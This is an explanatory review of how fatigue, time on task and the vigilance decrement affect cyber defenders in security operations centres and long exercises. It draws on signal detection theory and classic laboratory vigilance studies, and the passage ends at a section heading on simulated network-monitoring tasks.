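# Fatigue and Time-on-Task Decline in Cyber Defenders During Long Exercises

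## Defenders, shifts and the measurement of decline

The people who watch an organisation's networks for intruders usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), which also responds to intrusions. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) reported that 79% of these centres run around the clock. In an exercise, defenders (the blue team) protect a network for hours or days against attackers appointed by the organisers (the red team). In both settings, defenders look through many harmless events to notice a few harmful ones. Laboratory psychologists have long known that people tend to find fewer rare signals the longer they look, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

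If a defender misses an intrusion in the ninth hour of an exercise that they would have caught in the first, the result depends partly on when the attack began. This matters for trials in which an AI system attacks a network guarded by live defenders, because the organisers want to measure the attacker's ability separately from the defenders' fatigue. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because most experiments on cyber tasks last an hour or less, exercises last far longer, and "detecting less" can mean at least two different things.

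### A defender's shift

Filar, Seymour and Park (2017), in *Ask Me Anything*, interviewed and watched security teams while designing a chat tool for a software company. The shift they describe starts with a handover, in which outgoing analysts brief incoming ones on open alerts and investigations. The incoming analysts then watch a dashboard for automated warnings, which usually arrive soon. Alert triage, or deciding which warnings are real threats that need investigation, took half of the working time, which is four hours of an eight-hour shift. Writing up incidents took a quarter, and the handover and the closing report took an eighth each. Junior analysts have little authority to act on what they find, so they escalate suspicious alerts to more experienced colleagues.

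Crowley found that defender teams most commonly had 2 to 10 people and gave ten as the usual planning figure. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time people can cover, so a team of ten can keep about two people at the screens at any hour, before accounting for holidays and illness.

Counts of the alerts those two people face vary widely by source. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, counted between 24,000 and 134,000 a day at an American supercomputing centre, but these were raw alerts from a network monitoring tool, and software dealt with some of them. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 a day per organisation. A Ponemon Institute survey, sponsored by a company that sells AI for investigating alerts, falls in between. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating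 Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the survey found that the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, who investigated 37%. That would be about 230 alerts per person per day, or two minutes each. The user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a single high-severity alert, so most of those 230 investigations must be cursory.

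Nearly all the alerts do not point to a successful attack, and better rules would change this little. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains why with a calculation by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, which shows that when intrusions are very rare, even a highly accurate detector raises far more alerts on innocent activity than on attacks. In the supercomputing centre's data, Yang and colleagues could tie only 0.01% of alerts to successful attacks. Another 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly on something that had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, practitioners told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic that benign triggers caused most of their false positives. The analyst therefore usually has to work out whether what the tool detected has an innocent explanation, rather than whether the tool malfunctioned, and this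 takes knowledge of the particular network.

Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against the alert logs, 4 had left no network alert that would have revealed them, so closer attention to the alert queue would not have helped. Defenders also respond to information from other sources. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said that reports from users trigger a response, and 63% named evidence from proactive hunting.

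Filar and colleagues also observed multi-day exercises in which a blue team of 10 to 12 people had to find skilled attackers in a mock network and repair the damage. Defenders in such exercises know that somebody is attacking them. The signal probability (the share of inspected events that are real signals) is probably far higher than in an ordinary week at a SOC, and defenders may be more willing to report an intrusion.

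In a trial of an AI attacker, the organisers give the system a goal, such as copying a certain file, and let it make one or more attempts, or attack runs. A run counts as caught if the defenders correctly identify it as an intrusion before it reaches the goal. The organisers measure the share of runs caught and the time each detection took. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) applies the same idea to the defenders, using injected synthetic attacks to benchmark a SOC. In both cases the experimenter knows which events were attacks, which a working SOC never fully does. But the results of an AI attacker trial also depend on the state of the defenders, so a run that begins at four in the morning tests the night shift as well as the attacker.

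### What changes as an exercise goes on

Aviation regulators define fatigue broadly. *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, from the United Nations' civil aviation agency (ICAO), describes it as a state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock, or workload. This definition is adequate for deciding whether someone should fly, but too coarse for explaining a missed intrusion, because the causes develop over different timescales and respond to different remedies.

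Time on task is how long a person has worked without a substantial break. Time away from the screen interrupts it, at least in part. Hours awake keep accumulating through breaks until the person sleeps. Time of day acts through the body clock, whose low point Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2026), in *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness*, place at around 03:00 to 05:00. Hours awake and the body clock can both affect the same people. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, members of Antarctic winter expeditions did worse on two cognitive tests the longer they had been awake, and also did worse during their biological night.

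Fatigue also accumulates over successive nights of short sleep. According to *The impact of alertness vs. fatigue on interrogators*, recovery sleep can reverse the effects, but a five-day exercise may not allow time for it.

Practice can hide a decline caused by fatigue. By the second day, a blue team knows which server runs the scheduled vulnerability scan and which alerts it sets off every night, so it dismisses those alerts in seconds. If the team's results stay level from Monday to Wednesday, its members may be unaffected by the hours, or they may be learning about as fast as they are tiring.

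A simple comparison of a defender's early and late results cannot show what caused a decline, because several factors change together. If a defender gets up at 07:00, starts work at 09:00 and is still working at 21:00, the last hour differs from the first in time at work, hours awake, time of day and familiarity with the network.

Vieten and colleagues' meta-analysis of 48 studies shows that time worked, taken alone, can be a misleading guide to sleepiness. Sleepiness rose with hours into the shift on night shifts but showed no consistent pattern on day shifts. It was also highest on the first night of a block and fell over the following nights, whereas simple accumulation would predict a rise. Presumably many people start the first night after a full day awake. These are workers' own ratings on a nine-point scale, most often nurses', not detection scores, so a sleepy analyst may still detect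 an intrusion.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts after seeing many false ones. It differs from tiredness, and even a well-rested defender can have it, but the literature often confuses the two. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) counts alert fatigue as present when any one of three quantities passes a site's tolerance: the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, or the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. That fall in accuracy could equally come from time on task, lost sleep or the hour of night. A manager using this definition might therefore buy a better alert filter when the night shift is exhausted.

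The best reason for keeping the concepts apart comes from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than a million automated reminders. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, and acceptance was also lower when reminders were repeated for the same patient. The amount of work, measured in patients or visits per year, made no detectable difference. Responses to newly introduced reminders also did not decline steadily over the months, as they would if clinicians were growing numb to them. The study did not look at hours within a shift, and accepting clinical advice is a different task from hunting an adversary. Still, the results suggest that the make-up of the alert stream, rather than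 the amount of work, lowers acceptance, and an experimenter can vary that make-up without making anyone work longer. Roden (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, built a web application and a set of 73 true and false alerts to do this, and used them to study how the false alarm rate affects analysts' judgement.

Burnout is a lasting exhaustion and detachment from the job that develops more slowly than any of these, over months or years of strain. A defender may well arrive at a weekend exercise with burnout but won't develop it there. Because burnout stays roughly constant over a few days, it can lower a team's results throughout the exercise, but it doesn't explain why they were worse on the third night than on the first morning.

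### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

A hit occurs when a defender inspects a real attack and reports it, and a miss occurs when the defender dismisses it. A false alarm occurs when the defender reports a harmless event as an attack. The term refers here to the defender's error, not to the tool's false alerts, which are among the events the defender has to judge. The hit rate H is the share of real attacks that the defender reports, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless events that the defender reports.

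*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) is one of the few papers to report working analysts' accuracy on both real threats and harmless cases. Twelve analysts each triaged six real cases from their own SOC. They were correct 83% of the time overall, with 19 of 24 answers right on the two threats and 41 of 48 on the four harmless cases. The session lasted 30 minutes and a third of the cases were threats, so the result is a useful baseline for a fresh analyst but does not measure performance in the tenth hour.

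Ndichu and colleagues define decline over a shift by overall accuracy, which is a poor measure where attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is real, an analyst who dismisses everything is 99.99% accurate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do triage, says that the rate of missed attacks and the share of alerts sent on to an analyst have to be read together, since a system that dismisses every alert creates no work and misses every attack. The two measures have to be read together for human analysts too.

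Signal detection theory offers a way to combine the two rates. It separates how well an observer can tell two states of the world apart from how cautiously the observer responds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In this model, each event leaves the defender with some level of suspicion. These levels form one bell curve for harmless events and another, centred further up the scale, for real attacks, and the two curves overlap. The defender reports any event whose level of suspicion exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means that the defender is reluctant to report.

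Two formulas recover both quantities from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The formulas assume that both curves have the same width. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the calculation methods for the common types of task.

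In a hypothetical exercise, a defender starts by reporting 80% of real attacks and 5% of harmless events. Some hours later, the defender reports only 70% of real attacks. The interpretation of this drop depends on whether the false alarm rate, initially 5%, has also changed.

| Invented defender | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, if false alarms have fallen | 70% | about 2.5% | 2.49 | 0.72 |
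| Later, if false alarms have not changed | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

If false alarms have fallen to about 2.5%, the defender can tell attacks from harmless events as well as ever and has simply begun to demand more evidence before speaking up. If they are still at 5%, the defender has become worse at telling the two apart. (The criterion rises in that case too, from 0.40 to 0.56, although the defender is no more cautious towards harmless events than before. The two curves have moved closer together, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. A rise in c does not prove by itself that someone has become more reluctant.)

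A defender whose criterion has drifted needs a reason to report more, such as a reminder that attacks are still coming, feedback on the ones that got through, or a supervisor who tolerates needless escalations. A break may not help. A defender who has lost sensitivity needs relief, sleep or a second person checking the alerts. If that defender were told to escalate more instead, getting back to 80% hits with a d′ of 2.17 would mean false alarms on about 9% of harmless events. That is some 42 extra escalations for every 1,000 harmless alerts, which would take colleagues 7 to 14 hours at the 10 to 20 minutes each that *SherAgent* reports for serious alerts.

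If a trial records only hits, the hit rate falls from 80% to 70% in both cases, and the data do not show which remedy applies. They also do not show whether the defender opened the alert. If they did not, the miss reflects a full queue, and neither d′ nor c describes it. Ordinary SOC records do not provide this information either. Crowley's 2026 survey found that the most commonly reported metric, for the tenth year running, was the number of incidents handled, which does not show whether the right threats were caught.

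The missing false alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate if someone logs which alerts the defender opens and when. Almost all of those alerts are harmless, so the share that the defender escalates is close to the false alarm rate. The organisers have to decide beforehand what counts as harmless. A quarter or more of the alerts may come from outsiders' failed attacks, as at the supercomputing centre, and reporting one of those could be counted as either a false alarm or a correct response.

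## Vigilance experiments and the explanations for them

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on monitoring by military crews, they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite plenty of training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and his experiments became the model for most later research on vigilance.

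### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one equal step every second. The observer had to report each time the pointer skipped a step. It did this 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

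*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy in the two-hour watch fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually over the remaining three half-hours. Shalev calls the same early fall drastic, which may mislead, since observers still catch many of the signals late in a watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories, in which detection rates start at roughly 67% to 85% and end at roughly 50% to 75%.

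The half-hour break restored performance completely. So far this looks like ordinary tiredness, but Mackworth also had some observers wait for a telephone message during the two hours. Waiting made them worse overall. When the message came, after an hour, it urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A phone call doesn't rest anybody, so these observers must still have been able to detect skips that they had been missing. (A different kind of prompt failed. Mackworth told another group to be on high alert, and to expect more signals, while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone. It made no difference.)

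For a long exercise, the timing of the decline in detection matters as much as its size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies together to see whether one curve would fit them. For signals that stayed in one place, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a later analysis by Teichner in which at least half the loss occurred within the first 15 minutes.

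If the decline levels off after half an hour, it cannot by itself explain why a blue team detects less in the ninth hour than in the second. A defender who returned from a break 40 minutes ago would have declined about as much as one who returned two hours ago. Over a day with regular breaks, detection would recover with each break and drop again afterward, rather than fall steadily. Hours awake or something else may also cause a slower decline, but experiments of two hours or less are too short to detect it.

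Teichner had little confidence in the studies he pooled, and thought researchers had assumed the decline more than they had demonstrated it. Most studies gave people almost no practice, and few measured how well each person could detect the signal before the watch began. Many averaged detections over 10 to 30 minutes, which obscures the part of the curve where most of the change happens.

### What makes the decline steeper

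The event rate, the number of events per minute that an observer has to inspect, is one of the most reliable influences on vigilance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when events come faster, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately, and their performance usually declines more steeply over time. This holds even when experimenters hold constant the proportion of events that are signals. Irregular timing also worsens performance, apparently because people can no longer rest briefly between events.

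Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies (1977) also considered memory, sorting published tasks by whether the observer could judge each event on its own or had to compare it with a remembered standard. Sensitivity (d′, how well someone tells signals from noise) seemed to fall only when observers had to rely on memory and events came fast.

*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1979 experiment in which Parasuraman had listeners detect occasional signals in a series of sounds. In one task, the sounds were bursts of noise, and the signal was a tone hidden in a burst. In the other, the sounds were tones, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms both fell in both tasks at both rates, as they would if listeners were demanding more evidence before responding. Sensitivity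 fell only in the memory task at 30 sounds a minute.

See and colleagues (1995) concluded that observers lose sensitivity in many more situations than Parasuraman and Davies had thought. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the conditions. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, measured against the unexplained variation in people's scores.

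Their analysis also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness or loudness, from tasks with letters or digits. When people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose with event rate, from near zero at the slowest rates, around five events a minute, to 1.0 at sixty a minute. The predicted loss fell slightly at faster rates when people compared letters or digits with a remembered standard.

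Alert triage looks most like that last combination. An analyst reads text and numbers and compares them with what is normal on the network. The pace is also slow by laboratory standards. The average workload in the Ponemon survey, one alert every two minutes, is a tenth of the slowest rate in See and colleagues' analysis. (An analyst scrolling through log lines inside a single alert may pass dozens a minute, so the right rate depends on what one counts as an event.)

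An alert also normally stays in the queue until someone deals with it, whereas a radar blip fades whether or not anyone has looked at it. Live traffic displays are more like radar in this respect. Donald Broadbent, who did much of the early theoretical work on attention, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline at all when signals remain in view. Defenders working through a queue are therefore more likely to judge alerts less well after opening them, or to take longer to reach them, than to miss them.

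The evidence on complexity is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* contrasts an experiment by Harry Jerison with several by Jack Adams and his associates. Jerison's observers watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams's observers watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their detection rate fell little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. A SOC seems closer to Adams's conditions than to Jerison's, so its detection rate can stay steady and still be low.

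### Five accounts of the decline

Most active vigilance researchers hold that watching for rare signals draws on a limited capacity for processing information faster than the brain can restore it, a view known as resource depletion. The title of Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, summarizes the position well. If this is right, performance should decline faster on harder tasks, sensitivity should fall, and rest should help more than anything else. Helton and Russell (2015) note in *Rest is best* that blood flow in the brain does fall along with performance during a vigil. They also concede that critics routinely call the theory circular, since depleted resources can't explain a drop in performance if that drop is the only evidence of depletion.

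The rival explanation attributes the decline to monotony. On the mindlessness account, the task is so undemanding that people disengage and respond by routine. If so, anything that breaks the monotony should help, even if it is hard work. However, observers describe vigils as demanding. In Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, participants in a 12-minute online vigil rated the mental effort at about 80 out of 100. This doesn't rule out the mindlessness account, because a task can be both boring and effortful.

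Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed a compromise called resource control. They argued that capacity stays constant, but over time people lose control over where it goes, or choose to direct it elsewhere, and more of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. The account implies that off-task thought should increase during a vigil. It also implies that people can recover without rest if something brings their attention back, which fits well with the effect of Mackworth's phone call.

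It also fits the opportunity cost model of Kurzban and colleagues (2013), who treat the feeling of effort as a running estimate of the value of what else a person could be doing with the same mental processes. An hour of watching a pointer yields very little, so the alternatives look better and better. On this account, performance should depend on how much a detection is worth to the observer and how attractive the alternatives are. A defender who cares about winning an exercise might stay attentive longer than a student earning course credit, and a phone within reach might worsen the decline. Helton and Russell reject this account. They think its proponents have confused the depletion of particular mental processes with a general loss of willpower, which resource theorists never proposed.

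In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig proposed another explanation, which doesn't involve fatigue. He argued that observers start a session expecting too many signals and report too many. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. *The vigilance decrement* describes his analysis of 30 published studies as strong support for the idea. Such learning would raise the criterion (the amount of evidence an observer requires) without changing sensitivity.

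Craig's account may matter more for cyber exercises than the others. Defenders arrive expecting to be attacked. If the first day passes quietly, they come to expect fewer attacks, and on the second afternoon they may not report a doubtful event that they would have reported on the first morning. An organiser might put this down to fatigue, although well-rested people would do the same. Expectations can also carry over from training. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better in a later test than people trained with rare ones, however common signals were in that test.

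More than one of these explanations can be correct. The 2025 review agrees with Broadbent, who held that no single theory would explain all the findings, and suggests that researchers' efforts to prove their own theories may have slowed progress.

### Rest, a change of task, or no break

Breaks can help distinguish depletion from monotony as explanations for the decline in performance. If the observer has depleted a mental resource, a demanding interruption should help less than rest, and least when it uses the same mental processes as the main task. Almost any change should help if the observer is bored.

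Helton and Russell ran two vigilance experiments. Students watched small ovals flash up near the centre of a screen, one every 1.2 seconds, and pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 mm from the centre instead of 20 mm. Eight of every 44 ovals were targets. After two blocks of ovals, the students had an interruption of about 1 minute 46 seconds and then did another block.

In the first experiment, 266 students rested with a countdown on the screen, watched for a particular letter, or carried on with the ovals. Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, which is related to d′ and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after rest, but fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task and from 0.908 to 0.883 in the group that carried on. Responses slowed in every group, by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 without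 a break.

The second experiment had 521 students, blocks twice as long, and two more interruptions: a memory task with letters and one with the positions of dots. Helton and Russell predicted beforehand that students would perform best after rest, and next best after the letter memory task, which has the least in common with watching ovals. They expected dot memory and letter watching to follow, in either order, and continuing without interruption to rank last.

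| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Letter memory | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Dot memory | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

On both measures, the five conditions fell in an order that Helton and Russell had predicted. Their prediction allowed two of the 120 possible orders, so each measure had about a 1 in 60 chance of matching it by luck. They take this result as support for depletion. They find it hard to see how staring at a countdown could be more stimulating than a memory game.

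The individual differences between groups are less conclusive than the groups' ordering. In the second experiment, A′ changed reliably only in the group that rested and the group that carried on with the task. The three groups that switched to other work neither gained nor lost much, so changing tasks was enough to stop the decline but not to reverse it. *The vigilance decrement* also describes simulations by McCarley and colleagues (2021) in which A′ dropped whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, although true sensitivity had not changed. Some of the apparent loss and recovery of sensitivity may therefore reflect participants becoming more cautious and then less so. The response times do not show which occurred, because lower sensitivity and greater caution would both slow people down.

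Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, got a result that fits the opposing explanation better. Their participants also did a visual task about spatial locations, and either carried on, rested, or switched for a while to a different, demanding spatial task. Rest and the demanding task both reduced the slowing of responses, and accuracy did not differ between the groups. In a second experiment, people rated the interrupting task as more effortful and frustrating than the vigil, but said that the vigil bored them more and that their minds wandered more often during it.

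If the vigil had drained a general supply of spatial attention, harder spatial work should have drained it further. Supporters of the depletion theory can reply that the two tasks overlapped only in part, but they would then need an independent measure of overlap. Helton and Russell's own group that switched to the dot-memory task slowed less than the group that continued the vigil, so the two teams agree that switching tasks is better than continuing, but they disagree about how close it comes to the benefit of rest.

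Working analysts switch tasks constantly, as on the shift that Filar and colleagues described. If changing tasks relieves the decline even partly, few analysts at such a centre will experience anything like Mackworth's two-hour watch. An exercise that keeps one person on one live display for a whole morning is much closer to those conditions.

Helton and Russell note that breaks have not helped in some studies. They suggest that the participants did not know how long the break would last and kept watching for the task to resume. Similarly, a defender who eats lunch beside a phone that may ring at any moment is arguably not resting.

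The first experiment took under five minutes, though, and the second lasted seven minutes from the first oval to the last, not counting practice. Shalev regards it as an open question whether a decline within minutes and a decline over an hour are the same phenomenon. The figures in the table therefore don't measure how much a lunch break would help on the third day of an exercise.

### Sensitivity, caution or lapses

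Since psychologists first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became more cautious over time but did not lose sensitivity. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that sensitivity fell. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, judged that a stricter criterion explained at least part of the drop in detections in almost every study and the whole drop in many. Where sensitivity fell reliably, it fell by around 20%. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues then shifted opinion back towards a real loss of sensitivity.

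Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of those losses were an artefact. Observers in modern vigilance tasks rarely raise false alarms. When people become more cautious, hits and false alarms should both fall, but a false-alarm rate that is already near zero has little room to fall.

Suppose that a defender inspects 200 harmless events in each of two hours and reports none of them, while hits drop from 84% in the first hour to 69% in the second. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, analysts usually count it as half a false alarm, or 0.25%. Then d′ falls from about 3.8 to 3.3. A defender who had only become more cautious could produce the same numbers, because the further fall in false alarms would be too small to see in 200 events. The lower d′ would then wrongly suggest that the defender had become worse at telling attacks from harmless events.

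Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by having people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added lures, the names of animals without four legs, to draw more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures, they found that people became more cautious over time but did not lose sensitivity. When they grouped the lures with the ordinary objects, sensitivity again appeared to decline.

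Fraulini and colleagues (2017) responded to Thomson and colleagues with theoretical and methodological objections. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with Fraulini and colleagues that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the literature, and considers it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely. It also reports a finding in Thomson's favour from a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021), in which sensitivity appeared to fall only among participants whose false alarms had been close to zero from the start.

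An observer can also miss a signal because their attention has lapsed completely, which is different from becoming more cautious or less able to discriminate. Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, so they cannot separate these three explanations.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) avoided this problem by varying signal strength. They measured the share of events that people reported at each strength. Plotted against strength, this share forms an S-shaped curve, from rare reports of weak signals to nearly certain reports of strong ones. If observers demand more evidence, the curve shifts sideways. If they discriminate less well, it becomes less steep. If they lapse, they miss even obvious signals, and the top of the curve drops below 100%. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes between the early and late parts of a vigil.

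Later studies have found less evidence that sensitivity falls. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021) reports an online replication with 129 people. It found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of greater caution, and only anecdotal evidence, the weakest grade on the scale, of lost sensitivity. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) fitted psychometric curves to the data from Luna's large study, evidence for lapses replaced the evidence for a fall in sensitivity.

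Two recent conference posters from one laboratory show how much the results can depend on the task. In both, people watched a stream of images and had to notice the ones that stayed on screen slightly longer. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people were asked to respond only to the long images. Their sensitivity fell and their criterion rose. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people had to judge every image as short or long. The criterion rose again, but sensitivity showed no reliable change.

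Asking for a decision each time lets the experimenter distinguish a deliberate "no" from a failure to respond, which may be why the loss of sensitivity disappeared. However, the 2026 version also showed each image for about twice as long, which roughly halved the event rate and could also have protected sensitivity. A SOC faces the same choice of format. Requiring analysts to close every alert with a decision reveals which alerts they haven't opened, whereas if they watch a dashboard and speak only when something worries them, their silence could mean either that they saw no problem or that they weren't paying attention.

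### Small effects and large ones

A change in performance can be statistically convincing yet barely affect how many threats people detect. The clearest case is Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's vigilance task, which was presented to participants as cybersecurity monitoring. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set came from a normal source, whose numbers averaged 490, or a malicious one, whose numbers averaged 510. One set in five was malicious. The analysis compared the performance of 180 people in the first four minutes and the last four.

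The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during lapses. Their estimates of the numbers became slightly more accurate, perhaps through practice, and their criterion did not change. On their own, the changes in lapses and guessing would have lowered the hit rate by about one percentage point, while the better estimates would have raised it by about one point. The observed hit rate fell by one point, which is within the margin of error.

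The steady criterion is unusual, and Gyles and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Participants knew from the instructions that malicious values tended to lie above 500, so they could remember the cut-off as a number instead of relying on a feel for what looked wrong. A written escalation rule might keep analysts' criteria steady in the same way, but only for threats its writer foresaw.

Other tasks with digits have produced far larger declines. Gyles and colleagues point to an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues (2019) in which hits fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. In experiments by Warm and colleagues (1984), the decline between the first 20 minutes and the second was 10 points or more on several versions of a task. Signals made up at most 2% of events in Claypoole's experiment and at most 10% in Warm's, compared with 20% in the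 vigil in which performance barely declined. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the rarity of signals may not have caused the larger declines. If it did, trials with frequent attack runs could understate the decline in ordinary SOC work, where successful attacks are far rarer among alerts.

Small drops in accuracy per judgement may also compound when a task needs several correct judgements in a row. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (Hod, 2026) models a worker who must complete N steps in succession and starts over after any mistake. The chance of getting a step right falls with time on task. The chance of completing an unbroken run is the product of the chances for all N steps, so it falls much faster. With five steps, a drop from 95% to 90% per step lowers the chance of a clean run from 77% to 59%.

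Let F(t) be the share of workers who have not yet finished. For workers who usually fail, Hod derives

dF/dt = −Q(t) · F(t)

Whether every worker eventually finishes depends on how quickly Q shrinks. The boundary is where s(t) falls in proportion to t^(−1/N), which makes Q fall in proportion to 1/t. If s(t) falls faster, some workers never finish.

The same equation could describe attack runs. F would be the share of runs that defenders have not yet detected, and Q would be the detection hazard, the rate at which they detect the remaining runs. If the hazard falls toward zero fast enough, some runs would escape detection even with unlimited time. If it drops but levels off above zero, defenders would eventually catch every run that did not reach its goal first.

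Hod did not fit the model to human data, and its assumptions match laboratory measurements poorly. The derivation requires a success rate that is far below 1 and falls towards zero, but Teichner's curves flatten out after half an hour, and observers in the classic studies were still catching at least half the signals. The levelling-off case is therefore the better guess for the vigilance decrement, at least over the roughly two hours for which good curves exist.

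### Does the laboratory create the decline?

Peter Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) argued that psychologists partly create the decline by the way they study it. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. The experimenter picks a signal that means nothing to the observer, makes it rare and hard to see, and decides when the observer may stop. The decline may result from these conditions rather than from a fixed limit of human attention.

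Several findings support his view. Performance on Adams's complex displays declined little or not at all over hours. Mackworth's observers recovered when somebody telephoned. Researchers have also altered their tasks to suit their statistics. *The vigilance decrement* reports that the psychologist Donald Norman suggested to Jerison changing the experiments so that people would raise more false alarms, because signal detection theory needs them. Jerison objected that this might remove what made the task a test of vigilance.

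Some evidence suggests that the decline is not just a laboratory effect. The radar crews missed submarines before anyone studied the problem in a laboratory, although on a long flight the effect of time at the screen is hard to separate from the effects of cold, noise and hours awake. Gyles and colleagues cite two studies that found a decline in naturalistic tasks. The decline is also not limited to bored students. In a comparison reproduced in the 2025 review, the share of targets that jumping spiders detected fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while the share that people detected fell from about 80% to 70%. The spiders were also tested in a laboratory, so their results show only that susceptibility to the decline is widespread. Work records are needed to establish whether people decline in real monitoring jobs.

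Hancock's objection is strongest when the observers are novices, as they nearly always are. Teichner noted that the typical participant got a short orientation and then served for one or two sessions. He knew of at least two studies in which people missed considerably fewer signals with practice, but having sat through a number of sessions himself, he also suspected that each further one bored them more. A participant at a 1961 symposium on vigilance reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from day to day, which Broadbent explained as a gain in sensitivity. A blue team that improves from one day to the next could therefore still decline within each session, and comparing daily averages would hide that decline.

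*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained observers over several hundred trials until they detected certain targets automatically. Performance on those targets then stayed stable throughout the session, but it declined as usual on targets that still needed deliberate effort. A blue team's growing familiarity with its network may similarly protect it from tiring on routine alerts, but not when an attacker avoids familiar patterns and defenders have to make deliberate judgements.

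## Simulated network monitoring in the laboratory

Few experiments have measured how detection changes with time on task using displays that resemble a defender's screen. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found three laboratory tasks modelled on security consoles, all belonging to the United States Air Force. Guidetti's group then built a fourth in Western Australia. In these tasks people read addresses, port numbers and severity ratings, which is closer to alert triage than watching Mackworth's pointer. But no session lasted longer than an hour, so the results don't show how detection changes over the rest of an eight-hour shift.

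### Suspicious addresses and an eye tracker

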